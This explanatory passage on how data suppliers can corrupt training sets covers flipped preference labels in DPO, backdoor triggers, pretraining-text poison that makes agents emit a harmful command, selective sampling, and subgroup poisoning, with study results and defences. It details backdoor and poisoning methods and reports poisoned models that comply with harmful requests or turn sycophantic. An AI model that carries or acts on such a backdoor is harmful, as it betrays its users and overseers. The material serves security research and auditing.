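Benchmarks for language models have similar problems. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 20,000 test questions and flagged those on which stronger models were more likely to give a different answer from the official one. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the official answer wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others. Many errors came from mechanical labelling rules or were copied from older datasets.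 Several suppliers can therefore pass on a wrong label that none of them introduced.

Such systematic mistakes do more harm than random slips because a model can learn them as a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their test sets were systematic, and that larger models reproduced them more often than smaller ones. Honest mistakes can also be as one-sided as deliberate mislabelling. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates a language model extracting diagnoses from radiology reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model labels 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy correctly. It will label 95 sick patients and 45 healthy ones positive, so nearly a third of the positive labels will be wrong. If fewer than 5% of patients had the disease, wrong positive labels would outnumber right ones.

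Honest errors make any alarm based on wrong labels hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records, of which 3,300 are honest errors, and a supplier flips another 100. A perfect detector would flag 3,400 records, and only 3% of them would be deliberate flips. If half of the flags were false alarms, as in Northcutt's study, the share would fall to 1.5%. Counting errors in a random sample would not help either. In a sample of 1,000 records, an auditor should expect 33 honest errors, give or take about 11, and the supplier's flips would add about one. A high error rate does not prove an attack, since the rate in honest datasets ranges from below 1% to above 10%. Correcting wrong labels is still worthwhile, whatever caused them.

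### Flipped preference labels

In preference data, a flip means marking the worse of two answers as the better one. A dishonest labeller can do this without writing or editing any text. Developers can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the language model directly on preference pairs, without training a separate scoring model.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, flipped 5% of the labels in two public preference datasets, using an existing attack that makes models write longer answers. They then trained three models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO. On the smaller dataset, of 73,907 pairs, answers were on average 25% to 44% longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. On the larger, of 160,800 pairs, they were 55% to 163% longer, though the 163% figure has a standard error of 55 percentage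 points.

The team then looked for smaller sets of flips that would have nearly the same effect. They could drop 8% to 13% of the flips on the smaller dataset and 20% to 30% on the larger. On the larger dataset, this meant changing only 3.5% to 4% of the labels, and answers were still 27% to 127% longer. Flips can be dropped when a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features for comparing answers, because different sets of flips can then have the same effect on the model. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the team could not reduce the number of flips. Length is easy to measure, and these results do not show how many flips it would take to instil a subtler preference.

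A simplified model shows why chosen flips add up. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for a model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that training currently assigns to the recorded preference. An honest pair pushes the weights by β(1 − p)v, where β is a setting of the training method. If somebody flips the pair, it pushes them by −βpv instead. The difference between the two is

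β(1 − p)v + βpv = βv,

which does not depend on p, and so stays the same throughout training. An attacker can work out the effect of each flip in advance and pick a set whose effects add up to the desired change. Random flips mainly weaken the preferences that the honest pairs have in common.

The same result limits what an attacker can do. The features have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and each flip contributes at most 2β. An attack that requires a total push of size G therefore needs at least G/(2β) flips. In a real language model, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip varies and the attacker can plan less exactly.

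A defender can use the same calculation to find the pairs whose labels would matter most if flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers, tests removing those pairs before training, without trying to tell which labels are false. The test used 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test rather than a realistic rate. When the attacker had flipped the most influential pairs, removal cut the model's divergence from a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against flips chosen to reach a specific target, lowering the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when combined with a penalty that kept the model near its starting point. The method also discards correctly labelled pairs, and at lower flip rates this can outweigh the benefit.

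Flips can also plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in certain circumstances. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier attack that used only flipped preferences to plant a backdoor that produced unusually long answers.

An auditor would struggle to notice a 5% flip rate by having people judge the pairs again, because human annotators often disagree. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports that its human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of pairs, compared with 60% to 75% in other work. If two people err independently and equally often, 80% agreement means that each errs on about 11% of pairs, and 60% to 75% agreement means that each errs on between 15% and 28%. Language models used as annotators agreed with one another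 on more than 90% of pairs, but models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

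## Records that contain triggers

A supplier who only flips labels changes the model's answers on ordinary inputs, and a buyer who checks those answers against trustworthy labels may notice. A trigger lets the supplier change the answers only on inputs that contain a chosen feature, and ordinary tests rarely include such inputs.

### Two conditions

A model has a backdoor if it shows the behaviour the attacker chose when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like a model trained on clean data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes both conditions in terms of a buyer who tests a model before accepting it. The model must reach the buyer's required accuracy on test images the attacker has never seen, or the buyer will reject it, and it must give the attacker's answer on images that contain the trigger.

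The conditions are looser for a language model, because many different answers to a prompt count as normal. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) require only that the answer to a triggered prompt be close to the one the attacker wanted. They also measure how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned four chat models on poisoned data so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Averaged over five attacks, the poisoned versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied 10% of the time without the trigger and 90% of the time with it. The poisoned versions of Mistral 7B complied 58% and 89% of the time. But the original, unpoisoned Mistral already complied with 84% of the harmful requests, so a tester who saw only the 89% could mistake a permissive model for a backdoored one.

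### Why ordinary training learns the link

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. A supplier adds a small white square to ten of the dog photographs and labels them "cat". The classifier gives each photograph a score

s = a + b·m,

where a is the evidence from the animal's appearance (positive for cats and negative for dogs), m is 1 if the white square is present and 0 if it is not, and b is a weight that training can adjust. The probability of "cat" is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

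Suppose the classifier can already distinguish cats from dogs, so that a is 3 for a typical cat and −3 for a typical dog, while b is still zero. It gives each of the ten marked dogs a 5% probability of being a cat. Because they are labelled "cat", the loss on each is 3.05, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary photograph. At each training step, every marked photograph labelled "cat" pushes b upwards by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for the marked dogs. When b reaches 6, the marked dogs have a score of 3 and the loss on each has fallen to 0.05.

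The weight b has no effect on the loss for the other 990 photographs, because m is zero for them. The trained classifier therefore still recognises unmarked dogs, but it labels almost any dog with a white square as a cat. It learns this rule instead of memorising the ten photographs one by one because changing a single weight lowers the loss on all ten at once.

The attack would fail if white squares were common in clean photographs. If another 90 dogs had the square and the correct label, only 10 of the 100 marked dogs would have the label "cat". The best b would then give a marked dog a 10% probability of being a cat, and the classifier would still label it "dog". Attackers therefore tend to choose triggers that are rare in the clean data, or at least rare among clean records with the label they want to replace.

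A real image classifier has no ready-made weight for white squares, so during training its general-purpose parts have to become a detector for the trigger. Gu and colleagues found some of these detectors. A few first-layer filters in a classifier of handwritten digits responded specifically to the trigger. In a classifier of street signs, three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

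### Planted triggers and accidental shortcuts

A model would have learned the same link if the white square had got into the photographs by accident. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example of an accidental link, in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. According to the labels, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from would therefore have a strong predictor of the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs.

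A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of new X-rays from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, which appears in the corner of the image and differs from site to site. Even without the token, most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source.

To see whether a pneumonia detector would exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the share of each hospital's X-rays that showed pneumonia. They measured performance as the chance that the detector ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount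 Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' new images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the direction is clear. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar weakness in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

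Nobody meant to mislead these models. But Zech's team created the shortcut in the second training set purely by selecting X-rays, and a dishonest supplier who made the same selection would produce an identical dataset. Only intention would distinguish the planted trigger from the accidental shortcut.

Security researchers call trigger-like features in cleanly trained models "natural backdoors". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a competition for detecting backdoored models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones, which caused many false alarms.

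Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found natural backdoors in models that analyse or repair computer code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. The triggers were ordinary names in the code that happened to occur more often with one label than another. They worked less reliably than planted triggers, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs in the model's internal representation. Bias in the dataset was one cause, while the training settings made little difference.

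Natural triggers found in one model could work on other models fine-tuned on the same dataset. A supplier could therefore train a private model on a dataset it has not manipulated, search that model for natural triggers and later use them against the customer's model. The customer would not know about this weakness.

Tests on data from elsewhere can expose an accidental shortcut, because it usually involves something common, such as a token in every X-ray from one hospital. Those tests will probably miss a planted trigger, which is usually rare everywhere.

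### Altered records with wrong labels

The ten marked dogs are an example of the oldest form of backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to a record and changes its label. Gu and colleagues introduced it in 2017. They were mainly concerned with companies that pay an outsider to train a model, but they planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data.

The first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They covered all 90 ways of making a model misclassify one digit as another. The models' error rates on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images were not classified as the attacker intended. In another version, the trigger made the model classify every digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, so a backdoor can produce different wrong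 answers for different images.

They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing each trigger for speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

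Average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb trigger and by about four to five points with the other two. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect for each type of sign might have noticed these drops.

The attacker in these experiments could also adjust the training settings, which a data supplier cannot do. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack by changing only the data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set, made the attack very effective.

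This form is weak because a person can see that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with fewer than one expected in a random selection of 300. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, also describes wrongly labelled poison as often the easiest kind to detect.

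### Altered records with correct labels

An attacker can avoid suspicious labels by adding the trigger only to records that already have the desired label. In the cat and dog example, the supplier would put white squares on ten cats and keep the label "cat". This simple version works badly because the classifier already recognises those cats without the trigger. It gives them a 95% probability of being cats, so each pushes b upwards by only 0.05, about a twentieth of the push from a mislabelled dog.

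Turner and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. Even when they put the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the images slightly before adding the trigger, so that the subject would be hard for a model to recognise but a person would still agree with the label. If this lowered a for the marked cats from 3 to −1, each marked cat would push b up by 0.73. With 75 of these altered images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes.

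The team also checked that the models were relying on the trigger. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training. The models had learned to classify these images by the trigger and had learned little about the images' content.

Clean accuracy did not visibly drop, except when the researchers poisoned every image in a class. The model then depended on the trigger and failed to recognise that class without it. The researchers also tried a much fainter trigger to make the poison harder to see. Using it together with the random cropping and mirroring that developers commonly apply to training images raised the number of poisoned images needed to about 300.

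Attacks with correct labels generally need more poisoned records and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). One exception is the attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which poisoned only 0.05% of the training set and required the attacker to know only some representative examples of the target class.

An auditor cannot detect this form of poisoning by checking labels, because the labels are correct. Comparing the images with the original photographs would reveal the alterations, but the buyer of a finished dataset seldom has the originals.

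### Unaltered records with wrong labels

A supplier who controls only the labels can use an object that is already in some of the photographs as the trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, give the example of relabelling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", which makes the pencil a trigger. They searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside many others, and relabelled photographs that contained them. Models trained on these photographs behaved like models trained on photographs staged for the purpose.

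Such a trigger makes planted links even harder to tell from accidental ones, because the images are genuine and the object is ordinary. It is also less well hidden than a rare mark. A model that mistakes tables for chairs whenever there is a pencil will make the same mistake on a clean test set, if the set includes enough correctly labelled images of tables with pencils.

Wrong labels could plant a trigger even if it appears in none of the training images. A real network processes the trigger with the same parameters that it uses for everything else, so training on ordinary images also changes its response to the trigger. This would be impossible in the cat and dog example, where the weight b is reserved for the white square. If no photograph has a white square, m is always zero, and no choice of labels can change b.

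*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents an attack called FLIP, which has three main stages. The attacker first trains models on conventionally poisoned data, with triggers in the images, and records how their parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels that, when attached to the clean images, would push a model in nearly the same direction. Finally, the attacker keeps the wrong labels that the search favours most strongly and leaves the rest correct. The victim receives clean images with some wrong labels, yet training on them produces a model that responds to the trigger.

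The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for an attacker who wanted triggered pictures of trucks to be classified as deer. The wave is a faint pattern across the whole picture, the patches are small black and white blocks in the corners, and the last trigger changes only three pixels. Without flipped labels, no trigger succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Success, wave (%) | Success, patches (%) | Success, three pixels (%) | Clean accuracy, wave (%) |
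|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.38 |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 | 92.26 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 | 92.09 |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 | 91.73 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 | 90.68 |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 | 89.87 |

The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. Three changed pixels may have too little in common with the features of ordinary images for relabelling to teach the model about them. The choice of which images to relabel also mattered. Planting the backdoor took about ten times as many flips when the attacker relabelled random trucks as deer, or relabelled the images that most resembled the trigger.

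An attacker does not need to know which model the buyer will train. Jha and colleagues designed 1,500 label flips for one network and achieved a 98% success rate on a different network of the same family. The rate fell to 40% when the buyer instead trained only the last layer of a large pretrained model of another kind. Knowing the training images mattered more than knowing the model, and a supplier of labels has those images.

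Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack with the wave trigger. With 3% of the labels flipped, it succeeded on 99.73% of triggered trucks, averaged over three training runs. Clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. They did not reproduce the patch result, measuring 32.4% instead of 99.9%, but they put a patch in only one corner and the original experiment used all four, so the two figures are for different attacks.

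An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often a clean model makes the same error on inputs containing the trigger. When Dey and Islam tried to make a model classify dogs as cats, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time, but a clean model classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. For trucks and deer, the clean model made the corresponding error only 0.1% of the time.

Flips that make up 3% of a dataset can be much easier to notice within one class. Of the 1,500 flips in the truck experiment, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 trucks in its training set, so about 26% of them had wrong labels. An auditor who checked 50 trucks by eye would expect to find 13 mistakes, far more than carelessness usually leaves in a finished dataset. An auditor who drew 50 images from the whole dataset would expect only one or two flips. The attack is harder to find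 by checking trucks at the lower doses in the table.

Labels can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of an existing "teacher". A version of FLIP planted a backdoor in the student by adjusting the teacher's answers, even though researchers had thought distillation was safe if the student saw only clean images. These answers are usually probabilities, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, which give an attacker finer control than a single label. The attack was stronger than the version of FLIP restricted to ordinary labels. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher failed to pass to the student. In one test by Jha and colleagues, it worked on 99.9% of triggered images in the teacher and 0.2% in the student.

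### A backdoor planted in pretraining text

Pretraining text supplies its own labels, so an attacker who can publish text controls both the record and the label. In the October 2026 study described earlier, Hu and colleagues tested whether such text could make a finished agent run a harmful command.

They used the designs of three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and pretrained them from scratch on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens. Three stages of clean training followed. The models first learned from roughly 140,000 examples, about half of which were command-line tasks. They then trained on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally practised 200 command-line tasks with answers that a program could check. The attacker knew none of the details of this later training.

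The study compared two kinds of trigger. One, the "ordinary" trigger, was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a chosen company's computers, so a user there could set it off with an innocent request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test requests with subjects and phrasing that did not appear in the poisoned records.

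The study mainly measures whether at least one of 32 attempts at a request succeeds. This is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could achieve against an agent with many users, but the single-attempt figures in the paper's appendix better show the risk in a single use. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

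| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts (%) | Success in a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
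| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

The largest model therefore produced the command in about half of all single attempts when the ordinary trigger was present. The middle model did so in about one in nine. If each of its attempts had had the same independent 10.9% chance, the probability of at least one success in 32 would have been

1 − (1 − 0.109)³² ≈ 0.975,

or 97.5%, but the measured rate was 51.9%. The successes must have been concentrated in particular requests and training runs, with other requests almost never producing the command. The wide ranges point the same way. Two models with the same design and the same poison could differ severalfold in how often the backdoor worked, so a single test of a single model is weak evidence about the attack in general.

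The researchers searched the models' output for the command but did not run it. To check that this was a fair test, they had another language model assess a sample of the outputs. It judged that 98.5% of those produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have worked as written.

Two controls link the behaviour to both the poison and the trigger. In the first, the finished poisoned models received requests without a trigger. They never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tests. In the second, models that had gone through the same training without poison received triggered requests and never produced the command.

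Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time and the exact command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model.

Testing a model before fine-tuning could also have given false reassurance. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor in the 1.7-billion-parameter models worked on only 2.9% of requests after pretraining, but on 55.9% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean training taught them that format, which made the backdoor usable. The two later stages changed the success rate only modestly.

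The models also generalised beyond the file paths in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the largest model succeeded on 92.2% of requests with those paths and 92.0% of requests with similar paths that were not in its training data. A defender who blocked the exact paths found in some of the poisoned documents would therefore not have disabled the backdoor.

### Why stated rules outlasted imitation dialogues

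All of these results come from poison written as ordinary prose, such as technical notes that state the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried the more familiar method of imitation conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. These worked far less well. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 3.2% of requests after imitation conversations, compared with 92.7% after prose. In single attempts, the rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare string, the conversations had no measurable effect on the largest model by the end of training.

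The researchers suggest that poisoned dialogues teach a model a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training on thousands of honest conversations can overwrite. They suggest that poisoned prose teaches something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. Honest conversations train the model to be a useful agent but never contradict the false belief, so the model can still act on it in a format that didn't appear in the poisoned data.

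This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the dialogues in only 20, which may explain part of the difference. The study of computational propaganda described earlier is also evidence against it, because on the largest model, fine-tuning erased the effect of the poison that had no conversation markers. Perhaps a rule about a particular command, when learned from prose, survives fine-tuning better than a general preference does.

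If the result holds more widely, filters that look for odd formatting will miss the kind of poison that worked better in these experiments. A filter that discards web pages resembling chat transcripts would remove the imitation dialogues but miss the prose, and one that discards strange characters would remove the rare string but miss the ordinary file paths. A developer couldn't solve this by deleting every document with a matching path, because legitimate documents may contain such paths too.

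The prose is still open to detection because it states the rule openly and always leads to the same command. A search based on what documents recommend, rather than how they look, might turn up one unusual command recurring in thousands of unrelated texts. Hu and colleagues argue that their poison would be hard to filter, but they did not test any filters against it.

Poisoned records are harder to find when they make up a smaller share of the data, but the attack also becomes much weaker. The researchers tested smaller shares with the rare string and the largest model, using one training run for each. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of requests when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, on 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), and on 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two rates are too close to show which share worked better. In separate runs with only 250 poisoned documents, no model produced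 the command after clean training. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether the number of poisoned records matters more than their share.

The largest model in the study was far smaller than leading commercial systems, so success may or may not keep rising with model size. The planted behaviour was also as simple as possible, since the model only had to reproduce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could teach an agent something more flexible, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program it edits.

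## Skewed and biased samples

A supplier can also manipulate a dataset by leaving out true records. Wrong labels and triggers change individual records, even if the change is hard to see, but omission leaves the remaining records unaltered. An auditor who checked every remaining record against the original documents would therefore find no mistakes.

### What makes a sample skewed

A dataset is skewed if some kind of record is more or less common in it than in the population it is supposed to represent, by more than chance would explain. Skew is a property of the whole dataset, not of any single record. Whether a dataset is skewed also depends on the population chosen. A file of loans from one city may represent that city well and the rest of the country badly, so a buyer has to decide whom the model will serve before anyone can test the file for skew.

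Suppose a lender buys records of past loans to train a model that predicts repayment. The records could misrepresent future borrowers because the supplier removed some of the repaid loans on purpose (deliberate selection). The supplier may also have taken the records that were easiest to get (convenience sampling), such as loans made through a mobile app, whose users tend to be young. Records can also go out of date, for example if they cover a period when interest rates were low and few people defaulted.

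Historical injustice is a different problem from a skewed sample. If lenders charged the residents of one neighbourhood higher interest because of their ethnicity, and more of them defaulted as a result, a file that includes all of those defaults is still an accurate record of what happened.

People would call that file biased in the moral sense, because using it would be unfair. A sample is statistically biased only if it gives a systematically wrong picture of the population, and this one does not. Conversely, if a researcher includes ten times as many records from a small minority as its share of the population would justify, the sample is statistically biased, but a model trained on it may serve that minority better as a result. A buyer who compares a dataset with the population can therefore detect statistical bias, but not whether the people in the records were treated fairly.

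### How omissions change the odds

Borrowers in a district repaid 900 of 1,000 past loans and defaulted on the other 100. A supplier omits 700 of the repaid loans and delivers the remaining 300 records. Each of those records is true, but the repayment rate in the file is 67% (200 of 300) instead of 90%.

A general rule gives the size of the distortion. Let R be the number of repaid loans in the population and D the number of defaults. If the supplier includes a share a of the repaid loans and a share b of the defaults, the file contains aR repaid loans and bD defaults, so

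observed odds = aR / bD = (R / D) × (a / b).

The observed odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the two inclusion rates. In the district, the true odds of repayment are 9 to 1. The supplier included 2/9 of the repaid loans and all the defaults, so the observed odds are 9 × 2/9, or 2 to 1.

Dropping loans from a file changes the odds of repayment only if the supplier drops different proportions of repaid loans and defaults. Dropping half of each makes the file smaller but leaves the odds the same. Similarly, if a supplier omits 70% of the loans to people under 30, regardless of outcome, the repayment rate among the remaining under-30s does not change. A model will have less data about this group, but the data will not mislead it about how often they repay. Selection that depends on the outcome is more harmful because it can change the repayment rate.

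If the supplier chose the 700 omitted loans at random from the repaid ones, the apparent odds of repayment for every type of borrower in the district fall by a factor of 4.5. Applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, appear to have odds of 0.89 to 1, which is a 47% chance. A lender that approves everyone above 50% would reject them. If the lender has unmanipulated records from other districts and the model takes the district into account, only applicants from this district will suffer.

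A buyer who knew the inclusion rates could correct the skew by counting each repaid loan 4.5 times. Buyers seldom know these rates, and no weighting can restore a type of record that the supplier left out completely.

Asking the same supplier for more data would not help either, because more data from a biased process only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 300 records, the 95% margin of error on the repayment rate is about five percentage points, and with 3,000 it is less than two, but both estimates would be centred on 67%. *Categorizing Selection Effects*, a forum post on this kind of error, contrasts it with measurement errors, which often average out as data accumulate.

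Researchers have paid little attention to omission as an attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* lists the deletion of whole records as an area for further work. Abbas and colleagues describe it as less frequent because it requires influence over how the data are collected, but a supplier has that influence by definition. In their example, a contributor to a legal language model withholds every document about a particular statute, and the model then answers questions about that statute badly. The gap in the loan file is worse in one respect, because the model learns something false from it instead of only lacking information.

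### Choosing which preferences to include

Selection alone can also change how a language model behaves. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) picked subsets of ordinary preference datasets without altering any pair. Models trained on these subsets took on a persona, favoured a particular animal or object, or replied in Spanish even though the original dataset contained no Spanish.

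This happens because almost every pair nudges a model very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour, usually for reasons a reader would not notice. In a random subset, these nudges mostly cancel out. Suppose a dataset has 740,000 pairs, and their nudges towards flattery follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The nudges in a random 25,000 pairs will typically add up to a few hundred units at most, in either direction. The 25,000 pairs with the strongest nudges towards flattery average about 2.2 units each, for a total of around 55,000.

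In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected subsets of a public preference dataset. Training on one subset of 25,000 pairs made models sycophantic, and training on another made them express hostility to humans. A one-billion-parameter model scored the pairs, and the effect carried over to unrelated models of other sizes.

The same paper proposes detecting such a selection by searching for a written instruction that, when given to an unmodified model, best accounts for the preferences in the dataset. A second language model then predicts from this instruction how training on the dataset would change a model's behaviour. For almost every model tested, at least one of three searches on the selected subsets led to a correct prediction most of the time, while random subsets scored close to zero. This is promising, but the researchers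 tested the method only on datasets built to have a hidden effect, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset.

### Poisoning one subgroup

A supplier who can add or relabel records can more directly make a model fail on particular people. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks that target one subgroup and leave the model's performance on everyone else roughly unchanged. They measured target damage, the fall in accuracy on the subgroup, and collateral damage, the fall on all other inputs. The attacker does not need a trigger, because members of the subgroup get wrong answers when they use the model normally.

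The basic version adds records that resemble the subgroup but have the wrong label. The researchers defined subgroups either by annotations such as race and age or by using an algorithm to group similar records into 100 clusters.

One experiment trained a classifier to distinguish men from women using 7,000 clean images from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Adding 29 mislabelled photographs, about 0.4% of the total, increased the error rate on one cluster by 50 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 clean training images, accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters fell by an average of 61.6 points after the attacker added roughly 180 images to each. Attacks on the worst-affected clusters also reduced accuracy outside the targeted cluster, by an average of 2.9 points on UTKFace and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

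These results describe the most vulnerable clusters out of 100. The average loss over the ten worst face clusters was 32.9 points. A cluster with 29 training photographs would have only about 25 in the test set, so the 50-point figure is imprecise and partly reflects picking the worst result.

Clusters were generally easier to attack than demographic groups, but both were vulnerable. In a census dataset used to predict income, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when poisoned records outnumbered the group's real ones by two to one. On UTKFace, accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The classifier received only pixels, so it must have learned to detect race and age on its own.

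### When false labels outvote true ones

Flipped labels can be a majority within a subgroup and still be a small part of the dataset. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 loan applications includes 300 from one subgroup, and the correct label for all 300 is "approve". The supplier can make most of these labels wrong by flipping 151 of them. If it flips 200, it changes only 2% of the dataset, but two-thirds of the subgroup's labels are now wrong. A model that learns a separate rule for the subgroup will estimate that its members have a one-in-three chance of deserving approval, and will refuse them.

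As with the relabelled trucks, a random sample of 100 records from the whole dataset would give little warning, because it would contain only about two of the flips. Even if the model refused every member of the subgroup, its overall accuracy would fall by at most three points.

The attack depends on the model learning a separate rule for the subgroup. A simple model may be unable to do that, and the other 9,700 records then largely determine how it treats the subgroup. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are therefore more vulnerable, using 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and celebrity photographs. The main version of the attack flipped two thirds of a subgroup's labels, as in the loan example.

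Averaged over subgroups, target damage was 89% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on the census data, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs. The largest model's accuracy on a subgroup that made up 3% of the census data fell by as much as 80 points, compared with about 35 points for comments and 25 for photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the census data were most vulnerable because they include columns for the features that define each subgroup, whereas a model has to infer someone's age or hair colour from a photograph.

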